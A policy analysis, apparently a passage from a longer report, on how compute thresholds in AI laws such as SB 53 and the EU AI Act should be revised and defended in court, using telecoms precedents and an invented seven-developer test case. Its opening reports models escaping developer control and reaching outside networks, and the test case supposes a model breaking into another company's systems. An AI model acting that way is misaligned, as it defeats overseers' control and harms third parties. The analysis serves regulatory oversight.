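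An event can trigger a review only if someone notices it. Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November over its handling of the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, said the company later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which models escaped its control or reached outside networks. None of those incidents could have triggered a review until OpenAI disclosed them. Triggers that depend on a regulator's judgement have another weakness, because the regulator can decline to look into the matter, as the FCC did when consumer groups challenged AT&T's release.

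Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at predictable intervals and enough staff to make quick updates between them. The EU's telecoms code similarly requires a review at least every five years, and a change in the market can require an earlier one. The fixed date ensures a review even if the agency would prefer to avoid one, and the trigger allows it to respond to changes between dates. Triggers for an AI threshold need to be specific, such as a model below the threshold matching one above it on agreed tests, or a serious incident involving a model below the threshold.

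Who may start a review also matters. Only carriers can file forbearance petitions, and only to remove duties. Verizon's request to drop its duties had a deadline and took effect after 15 months. AT&T's 2002 request to tighten the rules on special access had no deadline, and the FCC took nearly ten years to suspend the triggers. An AI law would build in the same bias toward removing duties if it set a deadline for deciding developers' requests to leave the regime but none for deciding requests to extend it.

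### Choosing the default

| If nobody decides | Example | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The old line stays | SB 53; the EU's 10^25 threshold | Whoever prefers the old line |
| The duties lapse | Safeguards on the Bell companies' long-distance business | The regulated company |
| The company's request succeeds | Forbearance petitions | The regulated company |
| The line moves by formula | US merger notices | Nobody, if the formula is accurate |

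If the regulator makes no decision, the usual default is to keep the existing threshold. This is also the easiest option to defend in court, because companies know which obligations apply to them. It works well enough when the threshold covers companies it should release, since they will press for a decision. But when better training methods let capable models fall below the threshold, the default works badly because those models' developers have no reason to press for a change.

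A lapse would at least force legislators to pay attention. But it would also let a minority end the regime by blocking its renewal, and the Verizon case shows that a vacant seat and a tied vote can be enough to do that. A dispute over where to set the threshold would put every obligation that depends on it at risk.

If lawmakers have decided that the threshold should track a constant level of capability, a formula that applies only when a review is late avoids both problems. Suppose it halves the threshold for each missed yearly review. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls to a third each year, the threshold is 1.5 times too high after one missed review. Without the cut, it would be three times too high. If progress has stopped, the threshold is half what it should be, and some developers must do unnecessary work until the agency corrects it. The law could stop the automatic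 cuts after two missed reviews so that the error does not keep growing. It could also let the agency cancel a cut at any time by publishing a decision with reasons. A developer that wanted the old threshold back would then have to press for a review.

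## Court challenges and what limits them

A company that loses before a regulator can ask a court to overturn the decision. Its chances depend partly on the standard of review, meaning how closely the court re-examines the decision. Some courts check only whether the regulator acted lawfully and gave sensible reasons, while others hear expert witnesses and decide whether the regulator reached the right answer. American courts generally give telecoms decisions the lighter kind of review, but the FCC still took ten years to produce lawful rules on which parts of the incumbents' networks had to be leased to rivals.

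### Four attempts at one rule

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required incumbents to lease rivals parts of their networks, such as the wires into homes and the switches that direct calls. Congress let the FCC choose the parts but required it to consider, at a minimum, whether a rival's ability to offer service would be "impaired" without them. The Act did not specify how serious the impairment had to be. The regulated prices were low, so rivals wanted a long list of parts and incumbents wanted a short one. The D.C. Circuit recounts the dispute in *Covad Communications Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006).

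| FCC rule | When a rival was "impaired" | Judgment | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1996 | Its costs rose or its quality fell at all without the part | Supreme Court, January 1999 | Almost no limit on what incumbents had to lease |
| November 1999 | Its ability to offer service fell "materially" | D.C. Circuit, May 2002 | One national list, regardless of local competition |
| August 2003 | Entering the market would be "uneconomic" | D.C. Circuit, March 2004 | State regulators would decide the exceptions |
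| February 2005 | Entry would be uneconomic for a "reasonably efficient" rival | D.C. Circuit, June 2006 | None |

In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court agreed that the FCC could write these rules but cancelled its list of seven network parts. The FCC had ignored whether a rival could build a part itself or get it elsewhere, and had treated any extra cost as impairing the rival's ability to provide its service. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a company whose yearly profit falls from 100% to 99% of its investment can still provide its service. He told the FCC to find "some limiting standard, rationally related to the goals of the Act".

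The FCC added the word "materially" and kept most of the list, dropping directory assistance and some switches but adding high-capacity lines. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002), the D.C. Circuit objected that nearly every item still applied nationwide. By the FCC's own figures, at least three rivals carried traffic between exchanges in 47 of the 50 largest areas. The court also wanted the FCC to separate the higher costs that newcomers in any industry have at first from the waste of duplicating a natural monopoly, a network that one company can run more cheaply than two.

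In 2003 the FCC found that rivals throughout the country needed the incumbents' switches to serve homes and small businesses, because a technician had to move each customer's wire by hand. It knew that conditions varied, so it told state regulators to end the duty to share switches in places where, for example, three rivals already had their own. The D.C. Circuit rejected this delegation in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), because a federal agency may delegate decisions to its own staff but not to an outside body unless Congress allows it. The court then struck down the national finding too, since the FCC had conceded that it needed exceptions. The judges also asked for whom entering the market had to be "uneconomic", because an inefficient rival will lose money in markets where an efficient one would not.

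The court delayed the effect of its ruling for about two months, or until it had dealt with any request for a rehearing. It said this was appropriate given the FCC's "failure, after eight years, to develop lawful unbundling rules". It later refused to wait for an appeal to the Supreme Court (Converge Digest, *Court refuses to stay its order*).

### Why the fourth version survived

The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2005), which two commissioners opposed, ended the leasing of switches for homes and small businesses after a year's transition. For business lines it set numerical thresholds. An incumbent no longer had to lease a line at the regulated price if the exchanges met these conditions:

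| Type of line | Rivals with fibre connections in the exchange | | Business lines served by the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1 between exchanges | At least 4 at both ends | or | At least 38,000 at both ends |
| DS-3 between exchanges | At least 3 at both ends | or | At least 24,000 at both ends |
| DS-1 to a customer | At least 4 | and | At least 60,000 |
| DS-3 to a customer | At least 4 | and | At least 38,000 |

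The thresholds were higher for the slower DS-1 lines because these earn less, so rivals are less likely to build their own. Incumbents sued because they thought the thresholds were too high, while rivals wanted to be able to lease lines everywhere. The D.C. Circuit rejected every challenge in *Covad*.

The FCC could now connect its thresholds to evidence. More than two-thirds of the exchanges above its business-line threshold had attracted at least four rivals with fibre, so the FCC could reasonably infer that rivals might also build at the others. Its use of public data that neither side controlled also defeated the incumbents' argument that the court should hold it against the rivals that they had not disclosed their own figures.

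The FCC had also explained why it rejected the alternatives. Rivals proposed assessing each building separately, which the FCC expected to produce endless disputes. Incumbents said that rivals could buy special access lines at higher prices instead of using the cheap leases. The FCC answered that the leases held down special access prices, a point that incumbents had conceded in another proceeding. Once the FCC had given these reasons, the court would not replace its numbers unless they were "patently unreasonable".

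This part of *Covad* should still help an agency that has clear authority to choose a number. The court also relied on *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled. But the FCC suffered its three defeats while *Chevron* was in force, so deference had never been enough to save a badly explained rule.

The incumbents also had less to challenge by 2005, because the litigation had changed the FCC's policy as well as its reasoning, and the new rules gave them much of what they wanted on switches. The FCC's rules were under challenge for nearly seven of the ten years after the Act, counting from each order to the judgment on it.

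### A market definition fails in Britain

Under EU telecoms law, a regulator's decision stays in force during an appeal unless the appeal body or a court suspends it. These rules applied in the United Kingdom in April 2016, when Ofcom finished a review of leased lines for businesses. Ofcom had found BT's prices well above its costs and its service unacceptably poor, according to the tribunal's summary in *British Telecommunications plc v Office of Communications*. Ofcom ordered BT to lease "dark" fibre from October 2017. Rivals would attach their own equipment to the bare fibre instead of buying a complete service from BT.

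BT appealed to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which at that time reviewed Ofcom's decisions on their merits. After sixteen days of hearings, the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *British Telecommunications plc v Office of Communications* (2017) found three errors:

- Ofcom should not have put lines of every speed in one market.
- It should not have combined most of the country, including the centres of five large cities, into one geographic market.
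- It had misplaced the boundary between the competitive core of BT's network and the rest.

The tribunal could not determine what the right markets were, so it sent the questions back to Ofcom. According to Ofcom, BT dropped the dark fibre product after the July ruling, four months before the tribunal formally cancelled the decision.

According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's ruling of November 2017, all of the rules had to be set aside because Ofcom's price controls depended on its finding of market power, which depended on its market definitions. Ofcom planned to fill the gap using emergency powers, without consultation. BT and its competitors, who had opposed each other in the appeal, together asked for two weeks to respond. Mr Justice Snowden refused the request, saying the tribunal was not "a duplicate regulator waiting in the wings".

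Ofcom published the temporary rules on 23 November. Computing's *Ofcom launches new consultation on Dark Fibre Access proposals* reports that the rules ended regulation of lines faster than one gigabit per second, and of all lines in central Birmingham, Glasgow and Leeds. They kept access duties, price controls and quality standards broadly as before for slower lines elsewhere. Virgin Media protested that Ofcom had regulated without following its normal process. Ofcom eventually required BT to offer dark fibre in 2019, but only for links between exchanges where BT faced no competing network.

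### From the merits to legality

SCL's *Appealing a Telecoms Regulatory Decision* explains that even under the old standard, an appellant had to show that Ofcom's decision was wrong. The UK government (2016) wanted faster appeals so that consumers would benefit from Ofcom's decisions sooner. The *Digital Economy Act 2017* therefore required the Competition Appeal Tribunal to apply the principles of judicial review, under which a challenger normally has to show that a decision was unlawful, irrational or procedurally unfair. In *Sky UK Limited v Office of Communications* (2024), the tribunal said that it can now either dismiss an appeal or cancel all or part of the decision and send it back. Parliament later went further for decisions on network security, where the current section on the *Disposal of appeals under section 192* requires the tribunal to give the merits no special weight.

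TalkTalk and Vodafone, which buy lines from BT, tested the new standard in 2019 by challenging Ofcom's finding that BT lacked significant market power in central London. The Competition Appeal Tribunal received their appeal on 28 August, two months after Ofcom's decision (Competition Appeal Tribunal, 2019). It heard the case over five days in January and dismissed this part of the appeal on 5 March 2020 (*TalkTalk Telecom Group plc and Vodafone Limited v Office of Communications*, 2020). The two companies withdrew the rest in April. The ruling came a little over six months after the appeal and eight months after Ofcom's decision, whereas BT had waited fifteen months from Ofcom's decision for a ruling. BT's case was much broader, so the new standard can explain only part of the difference.

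CityFibre, which competes with BT in building fibre networks, lost a later case about discounts offered by BT's network division. The tribunal said that Ofcom's consultation could have been better but was "not so flawed as to be unlawful", according to Total Telecom's *Sun shines on Openreach’s Equinox prices as CityFibre appeal fails*. In both cases the lighter standard protected decisions that favoured BT. It makes a regulator's decision harder to overturn, whether that decision is too strict or too lenient.

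Dutch judges continued to examine the evidence closely. In September 2018 the Dutch regulator, ACM, found that KPN, the former monopoly, and the cable company VodafoneZiggo jointly had significant market power over fixed networks. Joint dominance is difficult to prove because the regulator must predict that two companies would follow a common course without any agreement. The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal annulled the decision on 17 March 2020 because ACM had not supported it well enough. The annulment released both companies from the access duties. ACM later accepted binding commitments from KPN on access to its fibre, but these did not open VodafoneZiggo's cable network.

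### Does close review correct real errors?

Incumbents defend court challenges on the grounds that a company should not have to open its network or cut its prices because a regulator misread the market. They have a good case on some of the decisions they challenged. The FCC's first definition of impairment would have covered almost any network part that a rival asked for. Ofcom put central Leeds in the same market as the countryside, although several networks competed for business customers in central Leeds and often only BT served those in the countryside.

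But an error in one step does not mean the final decision was wrong. After the British ruling, Ofcom still concluded that BT had market power over slower lines in most of the country, but BT's customers there had by then lost the dark fibre remedy.

Court review can also miss errors. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's special access triggers in 2001 as "an admittedly imperfect measure of competition", and the FCC suspended them eleven years later. The court had asked whether the choice was reasonable when the FCC made it, and could not check how well the prediction would turn out. A threshold that survives in court may still need an early review.

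### Size thresholds in EU platform law

The EU's recent laws on online platforms use numerical thresholds much as the AI Act does. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company is presumed to be a "gatekeeper", with extra duties toward competitors and users, if it passes thresholds for its size and for the number of people and businesses that use its platform. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has extra duties to assess and reduce risks. Several companies have challenged their status, or the costs that follow from it, in the EU's General Court.

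| Company | What it challenged | Judgment | Approximate time in court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Its status as a gatekeeper | July 2024 | 8 months | Lost |
| Zalando | The way the Commission counted its users | September 2025 | 26 months | Lost |
| Meta and TikTok | The method behind their supervisory fees | September 2025 | 19 months | Won |
| Amazon | The 45 million threshold itself | November 2025 | 28 months | Lost |

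ByteDance, which owns TikTok, met the numerical tests but tried to rebut the presumption. It argued that its high market value came mostly from China and that TikTok was a challenger to larger American companies. The court required evidence strong enough to clearly call the presumption into question, which ByteDance did not provide. TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU within a few years. The judges found some mistakes in the Commission's reasoning, but none that would have changed the result. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

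Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own goods and those of other sellers, but only the second activity counted toward the threshold. The company had reported more than 83 million monthly users but estimated that about 31 million should count, based on the outside sellers' share of sales. It could not show which users had seen those sellers' offers, so the court let the Commission count all 83 million. A developer could face the same problem under the AI Act if it cannot separate the computing used for a finished model from that used for related experiments.

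Amazon argued that online shops do not create the kind of risk the law addresses, and that the threshold infringed its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The court gave EU legislators wide discretion and found it reasonable for them to think that a very large marketplace could spread illegal products or content widely. Zalando and Amazon said they would appeal.

Meta and TikTok won on a narrower point about how the Commission had adopted its method for counting users. The Commission charges large platforms for the cost of supervising them, and each platform's fee depends partly on its number of users. It had set out the counting method in the decisions that fixed the individual fees. The court did not object to the fees themselves, but it held that the method was an essential element that belonged in a delegated act. It annulled the decisions but kept their effects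 in place for up to twelve months after the judgment became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

### What an AI developer could attack

A developer challenging a threshold revision would probably aim at one of four parts.

An agency can lose in court if it changes more than its statute allows, as *MCI v. AT&T* shows. In the 2004 leasing case, the D.C. Circuit also limited who can make an agency's decisions. A federal agency may ask outsiders for facts and advice, but it cannot simply approve their conclusions. If Congress created an AI regulator, independent evaluators could test models for it, but the regulator would have to decide which results bring a model under the law, unless Congress gave that decision to the evaluators.

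The FCC won in 2006 by showing what usually happened on each side of its threshold. An AI regulator could do the same with test results. In an invented example, 14 of 20 models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP pass a test for dangerous hacking ability, but only 2 of 20 models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 do. That would be a good reason to set the threshold at 10^25, although it would miss two models that passed and cover six that failed. The regulator would still have to explain why it didn't use the capability test alone.

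The counting method may be the weakest part of the EU's system. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to calculate training compute, including when to count the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Guidelines do not bind companies. Article 53 of the AI Act separately lets the Commission use a delegated act to set measurement methods for developers' technical documentation. If a model crossed 10^25 only because of a choice in the guidelines, its developer could cite the fee judgment and argue that the Commission had used the wrong legal form. The Commission could answer that the guidelines only interpret a threshold already in the Act. Putting the disputed counting rules in a delegated act would be safer.

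A developer may accept the threshold but challenge how it was applied, either by denying that it crossed the threshold or by trying to rebut the presumption, as ByteDance did. This is less risky for the regulator because a defeat need not affect anyone else. The regulator therefore has a reason to keep the general rule separate from decisions about individual models, so that a mistake about one model does not invalidate the whole threshold.

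Litigation is much less useful when a regulator leaves an outdated threshold unchanged. In California, nobody can sue legislators for declining to pass a bill. Courts can review some refusals by agencies, but they rarely force an agency to choose a particular number. The 2006 Verizon grant was an extreme example because no court would review it.

### When the legislature sets the line

*Legal Considerations* notes that several arguments against a regulation cannot be used against a statute, because a legislature does not need delegated power or a record of evidence. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), satellite television operators challenged the line Congress had drawn between systems that needed a local franchise and those that did not. The Supreme Court upheld the line because Congress could have had a rational reason for it, even though nobody had proved that reason with data. A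 developer whose only objection to SB 53 is that 10^26 is the wrong threshold would therefore have little chance in court.

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could remove California's threshold by passing a law. A president cannot do this alone. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it still needs a legal ground that judges accept.

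One ground for challenging SB 53 is that the US Constitution limits how far states can burden interstate commerce. This challenge looks weak because SB 53 treats developers alike wherever they are based. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states.

Free speech is a more serious problem, since SB 53 makes companies publish their views on catastrophic risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two other California laws, which required reports on how social media companies handle objectionable content and on online risks to children. Courts more readily accept requirements to disclose plain facts, so a requirement to publish a training compute total should be easier to defend than one to publish an assessment of a product's dangers. In December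 2025 xAI used a free speech argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. That law has no compute threshold, but a developer could make a similar argument against SB 53's publication requirements.

A size threshold can raise a free speech problem if it singles out a few speakers. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a handful of large papers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983, partly because it fell on so few. SB 53 also places its heaviest duties on a few companies. California could argue that it selected them for the risk their models create, and that its law does not target the press. The argument about risk would be weaker if the threshold no longer matched the risk.

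### Limiting the damage from lawsuits

**The regulator should publish its evidence file.** If it has already set out its data, calculations and answers to objections, a court will have less to criticise. Confidential compute figures make this difficult. In BT's case, a small group of lawyers could see secret documents but could not show them to their clients. When Ofcom told this group about its emergency plan, BT's lawyers could not take instructions from most of the company. An AI developer in that position might have to answer a calculation that its engineers had never seen. The regulator should at least let a few named engineers who do not design the company's models check the figures under a duty of secrecy.

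**The period for filing challenges should be short.** Companies have 60 days to challenge most FCC orders in a federal appeals court. Where no special deadline applies, they usually have six years to sue a federal agency, and the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that this period starts only when the rule injures the company. Under that default, a developer founded in 2030 could challenge a threshold set in 2027.

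Even a 60-day limit on court challenges now protects a rule less than it once did. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court let a company dispute an FCC interpretation in a lawsuit long after the deadline, because Congress had not clearly forbidden it. Congress could forbid such late challenges to AI thresholds, but a start-up that did not exist during the 60 days would then lose its chance to object. It would be fairer to let new companies ask the regulator for a review and challenge a refusal in court.

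**Challenges should go to one specialist court.** After the FCC's 2003 order, companies and states filed challenges in several appeals courts, and a lottery sent them to one court before they reached the D.C. Circuit. Using a single court avoids this detour and conflicting rulings. In the British tribunal, specialists such as economists sit beside a legally trained chair, and an AI court could include computer scientists. But other courts would be unlikely to correct a specialist court's mistaken assumptions, so the parties should keep a right of appeal on points of law. Specialists may also be more tempted to replace the regulator's judgement with their own.

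**A legal challenge should not suspend the rule automatically.** Suppose a regulator lowered its threshold and a court suspended the change for 28 months, as long as Amazon's case took. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 13 before the judgment. Many developers would consider the delay alone worth the legal fees.

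EU courts do not suspend a decision just because a company sues. ByteDance asked for a suspension but did not get one. Amazon won a temporary suspension of its duty to publish a database of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice ended it six months later. The Court accepted that publication might seriously harm Amazon but gave more weight to the purpose of the law.

A strict rule against suspending obligations during a court challenge can be unfair when the harm is permanent. A court can order the return of a fee, but it cannot make a published trade secret confidential again. Under an AI law, a court could suspend the publication of sensitive details but still require the developer to send them to the regulator in confidence, so that the regulator has the information it needs during the case.

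Legislators should plan for the regulator to lose in court. When the British tribunal cancelled Ofcom's rules, Ofcom had emergency powers to replace them. The EU court kept the fee decisions in force while the Commission corrected them. A threshold law should allow one of these remedies, with a time limit such as twelve months. Otherwise, a mistake in the counting method could immediately free every covered developer from its obligations. The drawback is that a company that has won its case must still obey the rule. It should at least be exempt from fines under that rule until the regulator has corrected it.

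## Four revision procedures tested on the events of 2026

Published proposals for revising AI thresholds differ on which models a threshold should cover. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes covering only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It recommends raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The regulator would then review the threshold twice a year. It could also tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute.

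They accepted that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but thought a regulator might raise it once society had learned to cope with a given capability, or if the regulator lacked the staff to assess every model above it. The staffing argument is practical, but it would let a legislature shrink the law's coverage by cutting the regulator's budget.

Anthropic's June proposal would set the American threshold at the figure that Erben and colleagues thought too low for Europe. The two positions differ less than this suggests, because the duties Anthropic proposes apply to the whole company, so an older model above the threshold adds little work.

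Arnold and Bernardo paid more attention to procedure than to the threshold number. They recommended predictable reviews with fixed steps, and using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second. They also suggested letting regulators exempt an individual model that had been in use for months without materially adding to the risk in question.

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to assign the definition of frontier AI to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. The federal body would consult the private sector, base the definition on dangerous capabilities, and update it regularly. Her main reason is that state, federal and European definitions may otherwise diverge. She does not say how often the updates would come or what would happen if one were late.

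The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's handling of AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. If so, a threshold that misses a capable developer leaves that developer unregulated and also deprives the state of the reports that would have shown the threshold was wrong (this is an inference from the paper's argument).

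### The California Government Operations Agency's report

California's review went furthest in proposing new powers but covered the compute threshold least. Newsom's September order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The emergency shutdown returned, but the recommendations Newsom announced in November include neither a new compute threshold nor the bill's power to update the threshold.

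The report does propose a change to who counts as "large". In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, agreed with the report that significant investment in AI research should make a company a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. This would cover a rich laboratory with few sales, but only if it was already a frontier developer, which under SB 53 requires a model above the training threshold of 10^26 operations. If legislators added only the spending test, a company could spend $4 billion a year on research, keep every model below that threshold and have no obligations under the law.

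Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report but pointed out that it leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and who pays the independent verifiers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would start work with legislators in January and "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to".

### The test case

None of these proposals is detailed enough to show what would have happened in 2026, so the comparison below uses four simplified procedures and seven invented developers. A law covering models above 10^26 FLOP takes effect on 1 January 2026. Every developer earns more than $500 million a year, so the revenue test excludes none of them.

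| Developer | Compute used for its largest model (FLOP) | Capability rank in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | 4 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Rowan | 7 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Maple | 2 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Pine | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 |
| Willow | 4.5 × 10^25 | 5 |
| Spruce | 3 × 10^25 | 6 |
| Hazel | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7 |

The law covers Oak, Maple, Pine and Hazel. In July one of Rowan's models breaks into another company's systems. Rowan then asks for a threshold of 10^25, which would cover all seven developers. Willow wants to keep 10^26, and Hazel wants 3 × 10^26, which would cover only Oak.

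Rowan trains efficiently, as Anthropic says it does. We give Rowan the incident because McCandlish thinks the models in the Hugging Face breach were below the threshold, though nobody has confirmed this with a compute figure. Even if Rowan were covered, it would have to report the break-in only if the break-in fit one of SB 53's four descriptions of an incident. All the results below are inferences from these assumptions.

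The four procedures work as follows, and each has been in force since 1 January 2026:

1. Yearly advice. A state department reports on the line every 1 January, starting in 2027, and legislators may then pass a bill. This is California's present system.
2. Formula. Every 1 January, starting in 2027, the law divides the line by the past year's measured gain in training efficiency. If a fixed level of capability now takes half as much compute, the line halves.
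3. Agency within a band. An agency may set the line anywhere from 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. It decides once a year, and also within 120 days of learning about a serious incident that involves a model below the line. It must publish its evidence, including tests of models on both sides of the line. If it misses a date, the line halves, but the law allows no more than two of these automatic cuts. A developer can win an exemption for a model that it proves to be weak.
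4. Ranking. The law covers the five developers whose best models score highest on the agency's tests, including models they use only internally. The agency updates the list every 1 January and 1 July, starting with the law's first day.

| | Yearly advice | Formula | Agency within a band | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When coverage first differs from the 10^26 line | 1 January 2028, by an ordinary bill | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
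| Is Rowan covered in July 2026? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who enters | Rowan, Willow and Spruce, if the bill sets 10^25 | Rowan, perhaps Willow | Rowan, and others if the tests justify it | Rowan and Willow, later perhaps Spruce |
| Who leaves | Nobody | Nobody | Hazel, if it wins an exemption | Hazel, later perhaps Willow |
| Data needed | Whatever persuades legislators | The yearly gain in efficiency | Compute totals and test results on both sides of the line | Comparable scores for all the leading models |
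| Who holds the data | Developers | Developers, unless the state pays for experiments | Developers | Developers, and outside testers after release |
| Who gains from pressing | Willow and Spruce, by stopping a bill | Willow, by disputing the measurement | Willow, by delaying the decision | Willow and Spruce, each by arguing that the other ranks higher |
| What a developer could challenge in court | Very little | The measurement | The evidence, the number and exemption decisions | Its place on the list |

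### What a vote costs in time

With yearly advice, coverage would not change in 2026 or 2027 unless legislators passed an urgency bill. If the governor signed one in April 2027, the new threshold would take effect nine months after the incident. AVERI recommended that Newsom call a special session or use his existing powers, because frontier AI will keep developing regardless of the legislative calendar.

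How long a new threshold of 10^25 would last depends on how quickly training methods improve. The Institute for Law & AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, puts the halving time at 16 months.

At the faster rate, a developer could match Rowan's January 2026 model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations on 1 January 2028, when an ordinary bill would take effect. About five weeks later, a developer could do so with less than 10^25 operations, and the threshold would no longer cover such models. At the slower rate, the threshold would cover them until September 2029. If legislators relied on the slower rate and the faster one proved correct, they would have spent a year passing a bill that covered these models for only about five weeks.

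Rowan has to get a bill through both houses, while Willow and Spruce need only one committee to stop it. Hazel is stuck too, because an unnecessary duty stays in place for as long as a necessary one stays missing.

The strongest objection to yearly advice is delay, and the best defence is that elected legislators answer for the result. There is also little to gain from suing a department that only gives advice. The Reason Foundation, in a commentary sympathetic to SB 53, still doubts that the department can persuade the Legislature every time the threshold becomes outdated.

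### Measuring efficiency for the formula

The two estimates also give different results under the formula. A 16-month halving time sets the threshold at 5.9 × 10^25 on 1 January 2027, which covers Rowan. A nine-month halving time sets it at 4.0 × 10^25, which covers both Rowan and Willow. Willow stays exempt as long as the official figure for the year's gain is below about 2.2-fold, so it has good reason to hire economists to argue for a low figure and to keep its training records private.

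Adjusting the threshold more often would not avoid the dispute over which estimate to use. With quarterly adjustments, the 16-month estimate would put the threshold at 7.7 × 10^25 on 1 July 2026, just too high to cover Rowan's model. The nine-month estimate would put it at 6.3 × 10^25, and the law would have covered Rowan before the break-in. Both estimates come from serious work, and a legislature would have had to choose between them in advance.

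Someone could measure efficiency independently by training models with and without each new technique. Erben and colleagues say such experiments are prohibitively expensive for researchers and raise the possibility of regulators paying for them. A public programme would reduce developers' control over the data, but it could test only techniques its staff knew about, so its figures would include a secret improvement at Rowan late or not at all.

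Setting the line at a tenth of the largest known training run, as suggested, is simpler to calculate and gives very different results. Oak's run of 4 × 10^26 would put the line at 4 × 10^25 and bring in Rowan and Willow at once. But according to Erben and colleagues, training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If Oak's next run were four times as large, the line would rise to 1.6 × 10^26. Oak's larger run would then release four competitors from the obligations, leaving only Oak and Maple covered, unless the others also trained larger models.

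A formula's main weakness is that it cannot respond to anything it does not measure. Rowan's break-in does not change the threshold, and neither would a new kind of model that became dangerous with very little training. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticised the AI Act's one-dimensional thresholds on similar grounds, as a departure from technological neutrality, the principle that rules should not depend on how a product works. An automatic update keeps the number current but does not address that criticism.

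### What the agency could prove by November

If the agency learns of the break-in on 1 August, its 120 days run out on 29 November. Public comment and legal review can take about 87 of those days, which leaves the staff 33 days to collect data and write a proposal. California regulations that agencies complete in the autumn normally take effect on 1 January, so Rowan would enter a year earlier than under an ordinary bill.

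Thirty-three days would be enough only if developers already had to file compute totals for models below the threshold. METR published its findings in late August 2026, in time for such a review, but McCandlish made his disclosure on 4 December, five days too late.

The agency would also need to check the totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. An auditor who relies on cloud invoices will miss computers that a developer owns. Software that researchers trained to recognise AI training from power use and network traffic was right 95% of the time, but nobody has shown that it would work against a company trying to hide its training. Ansari cites estimates that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop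 and another four years to spread.

Erben and colleagues recommend asking for two separate calculations. One is the hardware calculation that outsiders also use, and the other starts from the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. If Rowan's model had 400 billion parameters and learned from 29 trillion tokens, the total would be

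6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.9 × 10^13) = 7.0 × 10^25

If the hardware records indicated 1.4 × 10^26, the auditor would ask Rowan about the other half of that compute. It might have gone to failed experiments or to reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts and which would put the model above the threshold.

They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would work less well here, because an honest developer with better methods looks the same as one that has left some compute out of its report. The agency would investigate Rowan in either case. The investigation would still be useful, because if Rowan had reported honestly, the agency would learn that the threshold was too high.

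The outcome for Willow depends on the default, which lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 if the agency misses its November date. That threshold covers Rowan, so Rowan gains nothing by obstructing the review. But Willow's model used 4.5 × 10^25, so Willow would benefit from a missed date if the tests were going to justify a threshold of 4 × 10^25. It could gain about a year before a second missed date lowered the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25, which would cover both Willow and Spruce. A larger automatic cut would remove this incentive but would also cover more developers without evidence against them.

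Hazel benefits from the exemption. Its model used more compute than Rowan's but ranks far below it, so no single compute threshold can cover Rowan and exempt Hazel. Case-by-case exemptions can, but each one takes staff time, and applicants who are refused can challenge the decision.

A fair objection to the band is that it concentrates pressure on one office. The published evidence would make a bad decision easier to spot, but would not prevent one. The band's limits do protect developers from a sudden extension, and a court would see a clearer grant of power to the office than the FCC had in *MCI v. AT&T*.

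The band itself goes out of date. If the agency lowered the threshold from the original 10^26 to keep pace with efficiency gains, it would reach the floor of 10^25 in mid-2028 if the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, or in mid-2030 if it halves every 16 months. The agency would then need the Legislature again to go any lower. A lower floor would last longer, but it would give the agency more of the discretion that worries companies.

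### Who is fifth?

Of the four procedures, only the ranking covers Rowan by the time its model breaks into another company, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the compute threshold is failing. From January the list contains Oak, Rowan, Maple, Pine and Willow, and Hazel is free of the obligations without applying for an exemption.

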